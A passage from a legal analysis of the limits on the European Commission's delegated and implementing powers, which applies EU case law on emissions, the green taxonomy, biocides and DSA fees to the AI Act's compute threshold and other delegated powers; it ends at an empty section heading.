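Testing rules under the AI Act could fail in the same way. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the Commission prescribed a test that excluded misuse altogether, the test would be open to Dyson's argument, even if it gave very consistent results.

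### From 80 to 168 milligrams

The dispute over diesel cars involved an actual limit. The "Euro 6" standard, which the legislature set in 2007, allowed new diesel cars to emit up to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. These gases pollute the air and harm the lungs. Laboratory tests did not reliably show what cars emitted on the road, so the Commission introduced tests in real traffic.

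Few diesel cars could have met the limit in such a test straight away, so in Regulation 2016/646 the Commission multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor", initially 2.1. A car could emit up to 2.1 × 80 = 168 milligrams and pass the road test. The factor was later to fall to 1.5, which gives 120 milligrams. The Commission presented that remaining margin as an allowance for uncertainty in the portable measuring equipment. The higher initial factor also gave manufacturers time to adapt.

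Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which were trying to reduce traffic pollution, challenged the factors. In *Ville de Paris* (T-339/16 and others, December 2018), the General Court agreed that the Commission had exceeded its powers. The legislature had authorised it to adapt test procedures, but the emission limits were an essential element of the 2007 regulation, which required cars to meet them in normal use. If a car that emitted 168 milligrams could pass, the limit was in effect no longer 80, even though that figure remained in the legislation.

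Some tolerance for measuring error is probably unavoidable in any test. But a tolerance and a weaker limit can be written the same way, since both multiply the legislated figure by a factor greater than one. The reasons for the factor distinguish them better than its size does. An allowance based on the known error of the equipment makes the legislated limit workable. Extra room for manufacturers to adapt balances industry's costs against public health, and the Court of Justice reserved that sort of weighing for the legislature in 2012.

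The Commission did not rely only on an appeal. In 2019 it also proposed that the legislature write conformity factors into the law itself.

In January 2022 the Court of Justice set the judgment aside on appeals by Germany, Hungary and the Commission (C-177/19 P and others). It held that the cities had no right to sue, and did not rule on whether the Commission could adopt the factors. The General Court had allowed the case because it thought the regulation would stop cities from banning cars that met the new requirements. The Court of Justice held that the vehicle-approval rules prevent member states from blocking the sale and registration of approved cars, but do not stop a city from restricting traffic to protect the air. The regulation therefore did not directly affect the cities' powers.

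The 2018 judgment no longer has legal force. Its reasoning on Article 290 is still useful, because the higher court never rejected it and it fits closely with *Dyson*. In both cases the Commission had power over testing but used it in a way that changed what the legislature had required. A company or government with the right to sue could make the argument again.

### Nuclear power and gas in the green taxonomy

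The Commission won a far more controversial case in 2025. The Taxonomy Regulation, adopted in 2020, sets out when investors may call an economic activity environmentally sustainable. The activity must contribute substantially to one environmental objective, such as limiting climate change, and not significantly harm the others. The legislature delegated to the Commission the task of writing "technical screening criteria" for particular activities.

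Governments disagreed about nuclear power while they were negotiating the regulation, and the final text neither included nor excluded it. In 2022 the Commission included it, along with some uses of fossil gas, through a delegated regulation. Austria, which has long opposed nuclear power, asked the General Court to annul the delegated regulation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), Luxembourg supported Austria and nine other member states supported the Commission.

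Austria raised sixteen pleas, most of them about science and environmental harm. In the relevant plea, it relied on Article 290 to argue that including nuclear power was so political and controversial that only the legislature could decide it.

The General Court dismissed the action in September 2025 (T-625/22). A case-law digest by the Court of Justice of the European Union sets out its reasoning on Article 290. The court identified the essential elements from the regulation's objective and content:

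- the environmental objectives
- the criteria for calling an activity sustainable
- the requirements that the technical screening criteria have to meet

The legislature had settled all three. Deciding which activities qualify and writing detailed criteria for each were not essential elements, except for power generation from solid fossil fuels such as coal, which the legislature had expressly excluded. If the Commission had tried to label a coal plant green, it would have contradicted the law, as the Commission did in *Dyson*.

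The court also reasoned that the law would soon become obsolete if the legislature had to list every existing or planned technology. This should help the Commission in AI cases, where much of the technical content ages faster than energy technology. But rapid change does not by itself make anything non-essential. The legislature must first decide what the technical criteria should achieve.

The General Court held that Article 290 reserves the *essential* elements of an area for legislation, not the "political and controversial elements thereof". Disagreement among governments about nuclear power was therefore irrelevant.

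Critics thought this gave the Commission too much power. EREF (2025), a lobby group for renewable energy, called the judgment "a blank cheque for gas and nuclear" and said it let the Commission introduce politically sensitive measures by delegated act. Notre Affaire à Tous' *République d'Autriche c. Commission* (2026), a summary by a French environmental campaign group, found that the court was very protective of the Commission and repeatedly invoked the Commission's wide discretion when Austria disputed the science.

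In the Article 290 ruling, the court checked whether the legislature had set objectives and criteria, and it interpreted those criteria itself, so the "blank cheque" charge is exaggerated. The ruling's weak point is that the criteria were general enough for reasonable governments to reach opposite conclusions about nuclear power, and the court did not explain very well why choosing between those conclusions was not the weighing of interests that *Parliament v Council* reserves for legislation.

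Austria has appealed to the Court of Justice, as Vindobona's *Austria Appeals Against Taxonomy Ruling in Dispute over “Green” Nuclear Power* (2025) reported on 20 November 2025. Austria argues, among other grounds, that the Commission exceeded its powers because the delegated regulation settles fundamental issues in the policy area. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026. Until the Court rules, the delegated regulation remains in force, but the General Court's view of controversy is only a first-instance view.

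### Where the indicators conflict

Several indicators recur in these cases, though they sometimes conflict. A measure is more likely to touch an essential element if it requires a fresh weighing of interests, seriously interferes with fundamental rights, or contradicts something the legislature decided. It is less likely to do so if the law already contains the main policy choices and specifies what the Commission's measure has to achieve.

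Politically controversial questions are the clearest example of essential elements. *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* (Palumbo, 2025) identifies in the case law three kinds of choices that only the legislature may make: balancing interests to settle controversial problems, giving concrete form to key elements of the treaties' objectives, and laying the basis for serious interference with fundamental rights. Palumbo relies on these categories in objecting to the AI Act's vague description of systemic risk.

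Palumbo wrote this in August 2025, a month before the taxonomy judgment. That judgment weakens the argument from controversy, but not the whole case. A challenger could no longer rely only on disagreement about what counts as a risk to "society as a whole", and would have to show that the Act lacks criteria comparable to those in the Taxonomy Regulation. That is still a serious argument, since the taxonomy criteria set out how the Commission should assess an activity, whereas a phrase like "society as a whole" gives much less direction.

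A similar problem arises when legislation leaves a question open. The Schengen Borders Code did not specify what guards could do to a ship, and the Court of Justice held that the Council could not fill the gap. The General Court, however, allowed the Commission to decide whether nuclear power was sustainable, which the Taxonomy Regulation had left open. The consequences for individuals probably explain much of the difference. Border guards can detain people, while the taxonomy governs how companies and investors may describe an activity and does not ban anything. The Taxonomy Regulation also gave more detailed instructions. But neither judgment specifies how detailed instructions must be, or how much interference with rights they can justify.

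The AI Act falls between the two. When the Commission adds systems to the high-risk list, companies take on duties backed by fines, but nobody is detained. Removing a use from the list could matter more for fundamental rights, because people affected by that use, such as job applicants, would lose protections. The 2012 judgment concerned public officials using force and gives little guidance on this situation. The same power might therefore be easier to defend when the Commission uses it to extend the rules than to relax them.

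### When a number is essential

Some numerical limits are essential elements, while others are details that the legislature may delegate. In *Ville de Paris* the General Court treated the emission limit for cars, 80 milligrams per kilometre, as an essential element. In the taxonomy case it allowed the Commission to set its own emission limits for gas plants, one of which is 270 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. The limits in both cases have large economic consequences. The cases differ because the legislature had chosen the limit for cars and had given the Commission no power to relax it. For gas plants, it had set the general criteria and asked the Commission to supply the figures.

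Even where the Commission may set a figure, it does not automatically have the power to decide who exceeds it. On 2 December 2026 the General Court ruled on free emission allowances for two chemical companies, Ineos and Dow (T-180/25 and T-182/25). Plants whose emissions are above a benchmark lose 20% of their free allowances if they do not submit a climate-neutrality plan. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Kostenlose Zuteilung von Treibhausgasemissionszertifikaten (2026–2030)* (2026), a press release in German, explains that the Commission was entitled to set the benchmarks, but that no provision allowed it to identify the plants above them in a way that bound the national authority. The court also refused to imply such a power, because the member states could identify the plants themselves. The ruling concerned a missing legal basis, not essential elements, but a technical rule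 often needs both the power to set a figure and the power to decide who exceeds it in order to work.

The cases do not settle whether the legislature can write a number into a law and, in the same law, expressly allow the Commission to change it. The argument in *Ville de Paris* is harder to make in that situation, because the Commission is doing what the law permits. But the permission cannot settle the question, because since 2012 the legislature has not had the final say on what is essential. If it did, it could make any limit delegable by adding a sentence to the law.

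A court would probably have to ask what purpose the number serves in the law. If the legislature has defined a property, such as the energy a machine uses in normal conditions, and the number only identifies it, the Commission can change the number without changing the policy. A judge can compare the new figure with the definition. If the number is itself the policy, the Commission would make a new political choice each time it changed the number. A limit on nitrogen oxides is closer to this second case, because no measurement can show how much pollution a society should accept in exchange for cheaper cars.

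Many numerical thresholds both approximate a property that the law defines and determine how many companies bear the cost of regulation. A small correction to such a threshold might be a technical update, while a change that exempted half of the companies would look like a new policy, even if the Commission used the same clause for both. The courts have not said where a technical update becomes a new policy. The Commission's reasons for the change would matter a great deal. Evidence that the old threshold no longer identifies the right products would support its power to make the change, while a wish to reduce the burden on industry would count against it.

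## Delegated acts and the training-compute threshold

The compute threshold raises the question that the emissions and taxonomy cases left open. The legislature set the threshold at 10^25 operations in Article 51 of the AI Act, and in the same article instructed the Commission to change it as technology advances. Thirteen other provisions of the Act allow delegated acts. Most concern documents and procedures, but a few help determine which products and companies the stricter rules cover.

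### The fourteen powers

Article 97 of the AI Act lists every power to adopt delegated acts. This summary is based on the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A "notified body" is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products before sale.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
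|---|---|---|
| 2(13) | Limit certain high-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Other product law protects people equally well, and overall protection does not fall |
| 6(6) | Add or modify the conditions under which an Annex III system is not high-risk | Concrete and reliable evidence that such systems pose no significant risk |
| 6(7) | Delete those conditions | Concrete and reliable evidence that protection requires it |
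| 7(1) | Add or modify high-risk uses in Annex III | The use is in an area already on the list and at least as risky as existing entries |
| 7(3) | Remove uses from Annex III | No significant risk remains, and overall protection does not fall |
| 11(3) | Amend Annex IV, on technical documentation | Technical progress makes it necessary |
| 30(2) | Amend Annex XIV, the codes showing which systems a notified body may assess | Technical progress or new knowledge |
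| 43(5) | Amend Annexes VI and VII, on procedures for checking compliance | Technical progress |
| 43(6) | Require notified bodies to check more Annex III systems | The Commission considers how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity |
| 47(5) | Amend Annex V, on the provider's declaration of conformity | Technical progress |
| 51(3) | Amend the thresholds for systemic-risk models and supplement benchmarks and indicators | Necessary to reflect the state of the art |
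| 52(4) | Amend Annex XIII, the criteria for designating systemic-risk models | The change must specify or update the criteria |
| 53(5) | Set methods for measuring quantities such as training compute and energy use | The aim is comparable and verifiable documentation |
| 53(6) | Amend Annexes XI and XII, on the documentation that model providers keep | Technological developments |

Eight of these powers allow the Commission to change only annexes. Articles 6(6), 6(7), 43(6) and 51(3) allow it to rewrite parts of the articles themselves, and Articles 2(13) and 53(5) allow it to add separate rules.

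The conditions can be restrictive. The Commission can add a new use within one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement, but it cannot add a ninth area. The Act also treats relaxing the rules differently from tightening them. The Commission must delete an exemption in Article 6 if evidence shows that it endangers people, but it may choose whether to add a new exemption that evidence shows would be safe.

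### How the Parliament and the Council keep control

Each power lasts for five years. The term began on 1 August 2024 for twelve of them and on 27 July 2026 for the two that the Omnibus added, in Articles 2(13) and 30(2). The Commission must report on its powers at least nine months before a term ends. The term then renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before the end. For the compute threshold, the report is due by about the end of October 2028, and any opposition by about the end of April 2029.

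Either the Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's delegated power at any time, but revocation does not affect delegated acts already in force. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 and the Parliament then revoked the power, the threshold would stay at 10^26. Restoring the old threshold would take a new law, which only the Commission could propose.

The objection period is therefore the more useful check. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives both institutions three months from notification to object, and either can extend it by another three. An act can enter into force sooner only if both tell the Commission they will not object. If the Commission adopted a new threshold in mid-December 2026 and notified it at once, the change would normally take effect in mid-March 2027, or in mid-June after an extension.

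Blocking a delegated act is difficult. Under Article 290 TFEU, the Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. The Council needs a qualified majority. Neither institution can amend the act. If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and the Parliament preferred 5 × 10^25, the Parliament could only accept the new threshold or try to keep the old one. Most of the Parliament's influence comes earlier, while the Commission is drafting the act and consulting national experts. The Parliament and the Council receive the same documents as the experts, at the same time.

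### Amending and supplementing

Some of these powers let the Commission *amend* the Act, and others let it *supplement* the Act. The Court of Justice explained the difference in *Parliament v Commission C-286/14* (2016). The case concerned the Connecting Europe Facility, an EU fund for transport, energy and digital networks. The law behind the fund let the Commission adopt delegated acts "detailing" the priorities for transport spending. In January 2014 the Commission did so by inserting a new part into an annex of that law. The Parliament argued that a power to add detail did not include a power to change the law's text.

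The Court agreed and annulled the act. A power to amend lets the Commission modify or repeal non-essential elements that the legislature has laid down. A power to supplement lets it only work out details that the legislature left open, while respecting the whole of the existing law. The Commission must put those details in a separate act, so that readers can see which rules came from the legislature and which from the Commission. The Commission reissued the spending priorities as a separate regulation later that year.

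Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators. If the Commission amended the compute threshold, a new number would replace 10^25 in the text of Article 51. Supplementary benchmarks and indicators belong in a separate act, which would have to be consistent with the rest of the law, including the definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3. The Commission cannot change this definition because Article 3 is not on the list in Article 97.

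### How a model comes to have systemic risk

The legal criterion for systemic risk is a model's capability, not its training compute. Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if an evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" shows that it has high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the most advanced models improve, a model that met the definition in 2024 may not meet it today, even if the model is unchanged.

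The compute presumption in Article 51(2) makes it unnecessary to test every model in this way. *Recital 111* counts compute from the main training run and from other activities meant to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. It also describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and 10^25 as an "initial threshold".

A provider whose model meets the capability criterion must notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets a deadline of two weeks from when the model meets the criterion or when it becomes known that it will. If the provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model when it finds out that the model meets the criterion.

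The provider can try to rebut the classification in its notification, but it bears the burden of proving that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the provider's arguments are not sufficiently substantiated, the Commission must reject them and the model counts as a systemic-risk model.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a). It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. The annex also presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000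 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but only for objective, detailed and new reasons.

### A model with 400 billion parameters

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that it processes. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The total is about

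6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

This is close to the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. The formula leaves out fine-tuning and synthetic data, which the Commission's guidelines count toward the total.

| Situation | Does the law presume high-impact capabilities? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25, as now | Yes: the model used 3.6 times as much compute | The provider must notify, and the extra duties apply unless it rebuts the classification |
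| Threshold of 10^26 | No: the model used 36% of that amount | No extra duties, unless the model actually matches the most advanced ones |
| Threshold of 10^26, but the Commission designates the model | No | The extra duties apply because of the Commission's decision |

The model passes the current threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens, little more than a quarter of the way through training. The company probably has to notify the Commission even earlier, because it can calculate this before training starts.

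Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption but not the capability criterion. If the company had used unusually good training methods and its model matched the best available, the model would still fall under Article 51(1)(a). The company would still have to notify the Commission, because that duty depends on the criterion, not the threshold. But it would have much less reason to do so, and the Commission could no longer rely on the presumption.

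Now suppose the model is well behind the most advanced ones but has 50,000 business customers in the EU. The Commission could try to designate it because of its impact. If it did so on 1 March 2027, the provider could ask for a reassessment on or after 1 September 2027. The provider would need to do more than show that the model is below the new threshold, because the designation would rest on the criteria in Annex XIII.

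### When an update is necessary

Most of the powers in Article 97 are optional, but under Article 51(3) the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The Commission has some discretion in judging when an update is necessary, and the wording does not settle whether a court could force it to act.

The case for updating the threshold is strong. On 9 April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. Exact counts are uncertain because many developers do not publish their training compute, but a threshold that covers dozens of models does not single out the most advanced ones very well. The law still presumes that a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B has high-impact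 capabilities, more than two years after Meta released it.

In July 2025 the Commission was already planning to brief member states on an update to the threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law, and the Omnibus did not amend Article 51. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note made a review of the threshold one of the priorities for 2026, but by April the Commission had not committed to changing it. The threshold was still 10^25 in the Commission's published version of the Act as of 27 July 2026.

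Without checks on what providers declare about their compute, the Commission depends heavily on what they tell it, wherever the threshold is set. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that several civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to build the capacity for such checks.

### Testing six possible updates

The threshold looks like a non-essential element, because the legislature defined high-impact capabilities and chose the number as a provisional way to find models that have them. But the definition does not specify how close to the best model another model must be to "match" it, or how many models count as "the most advanced". Within the range this leaves open, choosing a number also determines how many companies have the extra duties, which is closer to a policy decision.

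Raising the threshold to 10^26 would probably be lawful if the Commission could show with evidence that models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations generally no longer match the most advanced ones. The reason France and Germany gave would be a poor basis, because Article 51(3) refers to the state of the art and does not mention the burden on companies.

The Commission could also lower the threshold. Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that could justify a change. More efficient hardware lets developers use more compute, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Better algorithms achieve the same capabilities with less compute, which can be a reason to lower it. If models trained with 5 × 10^24 operations began to match the best available models, the Commission could lower the threshold to include them.

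The Commission would have a weaker legal case if it lowered the threshold because older or smaller models were dangerous in absolute terms. The definition in Article 3(64) compares models with one another, not with a fixed level of danger, and a small model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack while being far less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission might still be able to designate that model if it had an equivalent impact, but lowering the general threshold for this reason would in effect change the definition, which only the legislature can do.

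Adding a benchmark is the update with the clearest support in the text, provided that the Commission uses a separate act. But Recital 111 calls for tools that are strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A test of mathematics alone would be open to the objection that succeeded in *Dyson*, because its results could be consistent without measuring what the legislature chose. It is less clear that the Commission could attach a legal presumption to a benchmark score. The presumption in Article 51(2) covers only compute, and creating a second one seems to go beyond supplementing a list of benchmarks.

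Replacing compute with capability tests would be riskier, because Article 51(3) covers amending "thresholds", not abolishing the presumption, and under the recital, benchmarks would supplement the compute threshold. Supporters could argue that a power to amend includes a power to repeal, and that the legislature called compute a useful approximation only as of the Act's entry into force. A cautious Commission would keep a compute threshold, perhaps a much higher one, and use benchmarks to identify capable models below it. If it wanted to remove compute from the law, it should propose a legislative amendment.

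A formula could keep the number up to date automatically. The Commission might set the threshold at one-tenth of the compute of the largest publicly known training run and recalculate it every January. If that run had used 6 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 6 × 10^25, and the model with 400 billion parameters would fall below it. A purely mechanical formula has the advantage of leaving little discretion. However, the Parliament and the Council could object only to the formula and not to each new number, and the threshold could change without anyone checking that the change was necessary. Also, if the formula relied on a private institute's estimates, that institute would in effect decide which companies have the extra duties, much as the scrap bodies in *Meroni* decided what steel companies paid. It would be safer for the Commission to use the formula as evidence and adopt a delegated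 act for each change.

AI Office guidance could not lawfully replace the training-compute threshold, because guidelines cannot amend a law and the Parliament and the Council have no right to object to them. Calling a new threshold "guidance" would not protect the Commission either, since in the sea-border case the Court treated supposedly non-binding guidelines as binding because of how they worked in practice. Guidance can explain how to count operations, although even this could move a model across the threshold. The Commission can already set binding measurement rules for providers' documentation by delegated act under Article 53(5).

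### Limiting high-risk duties under Article 2(13)

Changing the compute threshold adjusts how models are identified, while Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit the duties themselves. It covers AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The Commission must adopt the first delegated acts by 2 August 2027, a year before the high-risk requirements for these products begin.

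Suppose a company makes diagnostic software covered by both the AI Act and the medical-device rules. If the medical-device rules already require an equally protective risk-management process, the Commission could limit the matching duties in Article 9 of the AI Act. It could not limit the Article 10 duty to examine training data for bias unless the medical-device rules contained an equivalent duty.

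Article 2(13) applies to the wide range of duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and corrective action. These duties protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so a challenger could argue that only the legislature may decide when people can do without that protection. The recitals strengthen this argument a little, because they list reducing administrative burdens as one aim of the power.

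The Commission would answer that the legislature has already made that choice. Article 2(13) allows a limitation only if other product law provides equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must also specify which systems and duties each limitation covers, and under what conditions. The diesel case was different because the legislature had given the Commission no power to relax the emission limit. Article 2(13) also resembles the taxonomy case, in which the General Court accepted that the Commission could apply general criteria to particular activities.

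But levels of protection are harder to compare than exhaust gas measurements. A product law might protect patients from injury very well and do little about discrimination. Article 2(13) refers to equivalent protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights", and the Commission could read the "or" to mean that strong safety rules are enough. That reading would be hard to defend where the duty being limited also protects fundamental rights, because limiting it could reduce the overall level of protection.

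A further difficulty is that Article 2(13) and recital 5 describe the delegated acts as supplementing the Act, while recital 45 includes this power among those to "amend" non-essential elements. Under *Parliament v Commission*, a supplementing act must respect the whole law, and an act that stops part of Article 9 from applying does not obviously do so. The Commission's best reply is that Article 2(13) itself permits the limitation, and the delegated act only specifies where that limitation applies. This reading is reasonable, but no company gets any relief until the Commission adopts a delegated act.

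The power in Article 2(13) would therefore probably survive a challenge, but individual acts adopted under it could fail. An act that compared the two sets of rules duty by duty would be fairly safe, while one that exempted a whole product sector because its rules were "broadly equivalent" would be much easier to attack. The legislature made a sector-wide change itself in 2026, when the Omnibus exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Omnibus also required the Commission to add corresponding AI requirements to the separate Machinery Regulation by delegated act. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

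### Why the legislature had to add the new bans

The Commission has no delegated power over Article 5, so the Parliament and the Council had to add the 2026 bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material themselves.

The text they adopted contains many choices that a technical update could not easily justify. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to produce such material, or if that result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of producing such material. The ban on intimate images covers realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, and it leaves room for medical uses and art that does not depict people realistically. The separate ban on child sexual abuse material exempts activities that national law permits, such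 as criminal investigations.

Each of these choices balances the protection of victims against other interests. In recital 14 the legislature acknowledged that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and explained why it considered the interference proportionate. In the sea-border case, the Court reserved this weighing of interests and rights for legislation. Even if the legislature had added Article 5 to the list in Article 97, a general power to create new bans would probably have been invalid.

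## Implementing acts and the border with delegated acts

The Commission can also adopt implementing acts under Article 291 TFEU, which are binding rules that leave the content of the AI Act unchanged. Where a law needs uniform conditions across the EU, the legislature must empower the Commission or, in special cases, the Council to set them.

A delegated act must apply generally, whereas an implementing act can also concern a single company. For example, a template for every provider and a decision suspending one testing body can both be implementing acts.

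Article 291 gives national governments control over the Commission's implementing work because they would otherwise do it themselves. Regulation 182/2011 sets out two procedures. In the advisory procedure, a committee of national representatives gives an opinion that the Commission must consider but need not follow. In the examination procedure, which the AI Act uses, the committee can block a draft.

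### The examination procedure

Each member state has one representative on the committee. A Commission official chairs it but has no vote. The procedure has four steps:

1. The chair sends the committee a draft, normally at least 14 days before the meeting.
2. The representatives discuss the draft and can suggest changes. The chair can present amended versions until the vote.
3. The representatives vote by the Council's qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 states and 65% of the population.
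4. The Commission adopts the draft, drops it or tries again, depending on the result.

These four invented votes show the possible results:

| Vote | Result | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| 18 states with 70% of the population in favour, 9 against | Positive opinion | It must adopt the draft |
| 16 states with 60% of the population in favour, 11 against | No opinion | It may normally adopt the draft |
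| 13 states in favour, 14 against | No opinion, but a majority of states object | It cannot adopt this draft without going to an appeal committee |
| 11 states in favour, 16 states with 68% of the population against | Negative opinion | It cannot adopt this draft without going to an appeal committee |

A vote that produces no opinion also blocks the draft if the underlying law provides for this, which the AI Act does not, or if the draft concerns certain sensitive fields, including the protection of human health or safety. Governments could argue that this field covers, for example, technical rules for AI in medical devices.

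If the committee blocks a draft, the Commission can bring an amended version back to it within two months or take the original to the appeal committee within one month. The appeal committee also has one representative per member state, usually a more senior one, and votes by the same qualified majority. Only a negative opinion from the appeal committee stops the draft. In 2023, governments failed to reach a qualified majority for or against renewing the approval of the weedkiller glyphosate in either committee, and the Commission renewed it for ten years.

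The Parliament has no veto over implementing acts. If the Parliament or the Council tells the Commission that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, the Commission must review the draft but can still go ahead with it. By contrast, either the Parliament or the Council can block a finished delegated act, and national experts only give advice on it. Implementing acts can also be faster because they have no three-month objection period.

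### How the Court separates the two kinds of act

This difference in control explains why the institutions have gone to court over which kind of act a law should use. In *Biocides* (C-427/12, 2014), the Commission challenged a law that let it use an implementing act to set the fees companies pay the European Chemicals Agency for work on products such as disinfectants. The Commission argued that setting these fees supplemented the law and therefore required a delegated act.

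The Court of Justice disagreed. It said that the Commission uses an implementing power to add further detail to a law so that the law applies uniformly. The legislature had already set the main principles, including that the fees should cover the agency's costs and take account of small companies' needs. The Court also gave the legislature considerable freedom, saying it would intervene only if the legislature had made a manifest error in thinking that the law needed only further detail and uniform conditions.

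The Commission argued the opposite in the visa reciprocity case (C-88/14, 2015). EU law lets citizens of certain countries visit without a visa. If one of those countries required visas from citizens of a member state, the Commission could suspend the exemption for some of that country's citizens by implementing act and, if the problem continued, for all of them by delegated act. The Commission wanted the full suspension to be an implementing act as well.

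The Court upheld the delegated power because the wider suspension temporarily amended the content of the legislation. It added that the classification does not depend on how much discretion the Commission has. A highly technical measure that leaves the Commission almost no choice can still require a delegated act if it changes the law.

*EURES* (C-65/13, 2014) concerned what the Commission may do once it has an implementing power. The Commission had reorganised EURES, a network through which national employment services share job vacancies, and the Parliament argued that this went beyond implementation. The Court held that an implementing act must respect the essential general aims of the law, be necessary or appropriate for carrying it out, and not amend or supplement it, even in its non-essential elements. The Court found that the reorganisation met this test.

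The Court interpreted "further detail" broadly in *Fenix* (C-695/20, 2023). Fenix runs OnlyFans, a website where subscribers pay creators for content. Fenix kept 20% of each payment and paid value added tax (VAT) only on that share. The EU's VAT directive treats anyone who sells a service in their own name on someone else's behalf as the seller. A Council implementing regulation presumed that online platforms do this. Platforms that authorise the payment or the delivery, or set the general terms, could not rebut the presumption.

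Fenix therefore owed VAT on the whole payment, an amount about five times as large. It argued that the Council had changed the directive, but the Court held that the Council had only specified how the existing rule applies to platforms. A measure can thus count as implementation even if it has large financial consequences.

The border between implementing and delegated acts is still unclear. In *Parliament v Commission* the Court described supplementing a law as working out details that the legislature left open, which is much like the "further detail" in *Biocides*. Where the two overlap, the legislature can largely choose which power to give. But an implementing act can never amend a law, so the Commission could not use one to raise the AI Act's compute threshold. It also could not use one to supplement the benchmarks for systemic-risk models, because the legislature reserved that task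 for delegated acts in Article 51(3).

### The Meta and TikTok fees

In September 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission had put a measurement method in the wrong kind of act. The dispute arose under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. The Commission can designate a service as "very large", which brings extra duties, if about 10% of the EU population uses it each month (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). That was 45 million people when the Commission made its first designations.

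Providers of designated services pay an annual fee to cover the cost of supervision. Under Article 43 of the DSA, the Commission had to set out the "detailed methodology" for the fees in a delegated act and then fix each provider's fee by implementing act, using the advisory procedure. The fee had to be proportionate to the service's average number of monthly users.

The delegated regulation that the Commission adopted in March 2023 contained a formula that used the number of users, but did not explain how to count them. It only listed where the number could come from: figures that providers reported, information that the Commission requested, or "any other information available".

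In November 2023 the Commission set the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Providers had counted their users in different ways, and some treated their methods or figures as confidential. The Commission therefore made its own estimates using data from two outside companies, SensorTower and Similarweb. It described this common method in an annex to each fee decision.

In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the providers' own figures, and that it had no power to set a counting method through an implementing act. The General Court of the European Union rejected the first argument and accepted the second. Meta won its case, T-55/24, on the same ground that day.

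The court did not object to a common method. Each service's fee depends on its number of users relative to the others, so the Commission had good reason to count every service's users in the same way. But by attaching the method to individual decisions, the Commission avoided the scrutiny that comes with a delegated act.

The court called the counting method "an essential and indispensable element" of determining the fee. It meant that a detailed method for setting the fee had to include enough detail about counting users, and the delegated regulation contained no more detail on this than the DSA itself. The court did not mean an essential element under Article 290, which the Commission could not have set at all.

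The Commission made three arguments in its defence:

- **Frequent updates.** It said that a very detailed method in a delegated act would be "counter-productive" because it might need updating every year. The court replied that the legislature had expected market and technical changes to affect user counts, and had given them in the DSA's recitals as the reason for using delegated acts.
- **Confidentiality.** It wanted to protect business secrets and other companies' data. The court found no evidence that an implementing decision would protect them better, and noted that the confidential information did not appear in either document.
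- **Giving reasons.** It described the annex as an explanation of how it had calculated the fee. Given its wording, content and length, the court treated the annex as a general document meant to apply to all providers.

The court also found that neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation gave the Commission power to complete the fee method through an implementing act. It annulled the decisions without ruling on TikTok's complaint that the method treated platforms unequally.

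The judgments do not require a delegated act for every method of calculating fees. In *Biocides*, the Court accepted the legislature's choice of an implementing act for the chemicals agency's fees. The Commission had to use a delegated act under the DSA because the legislature had chosen one there.

### Twelve months that have not started

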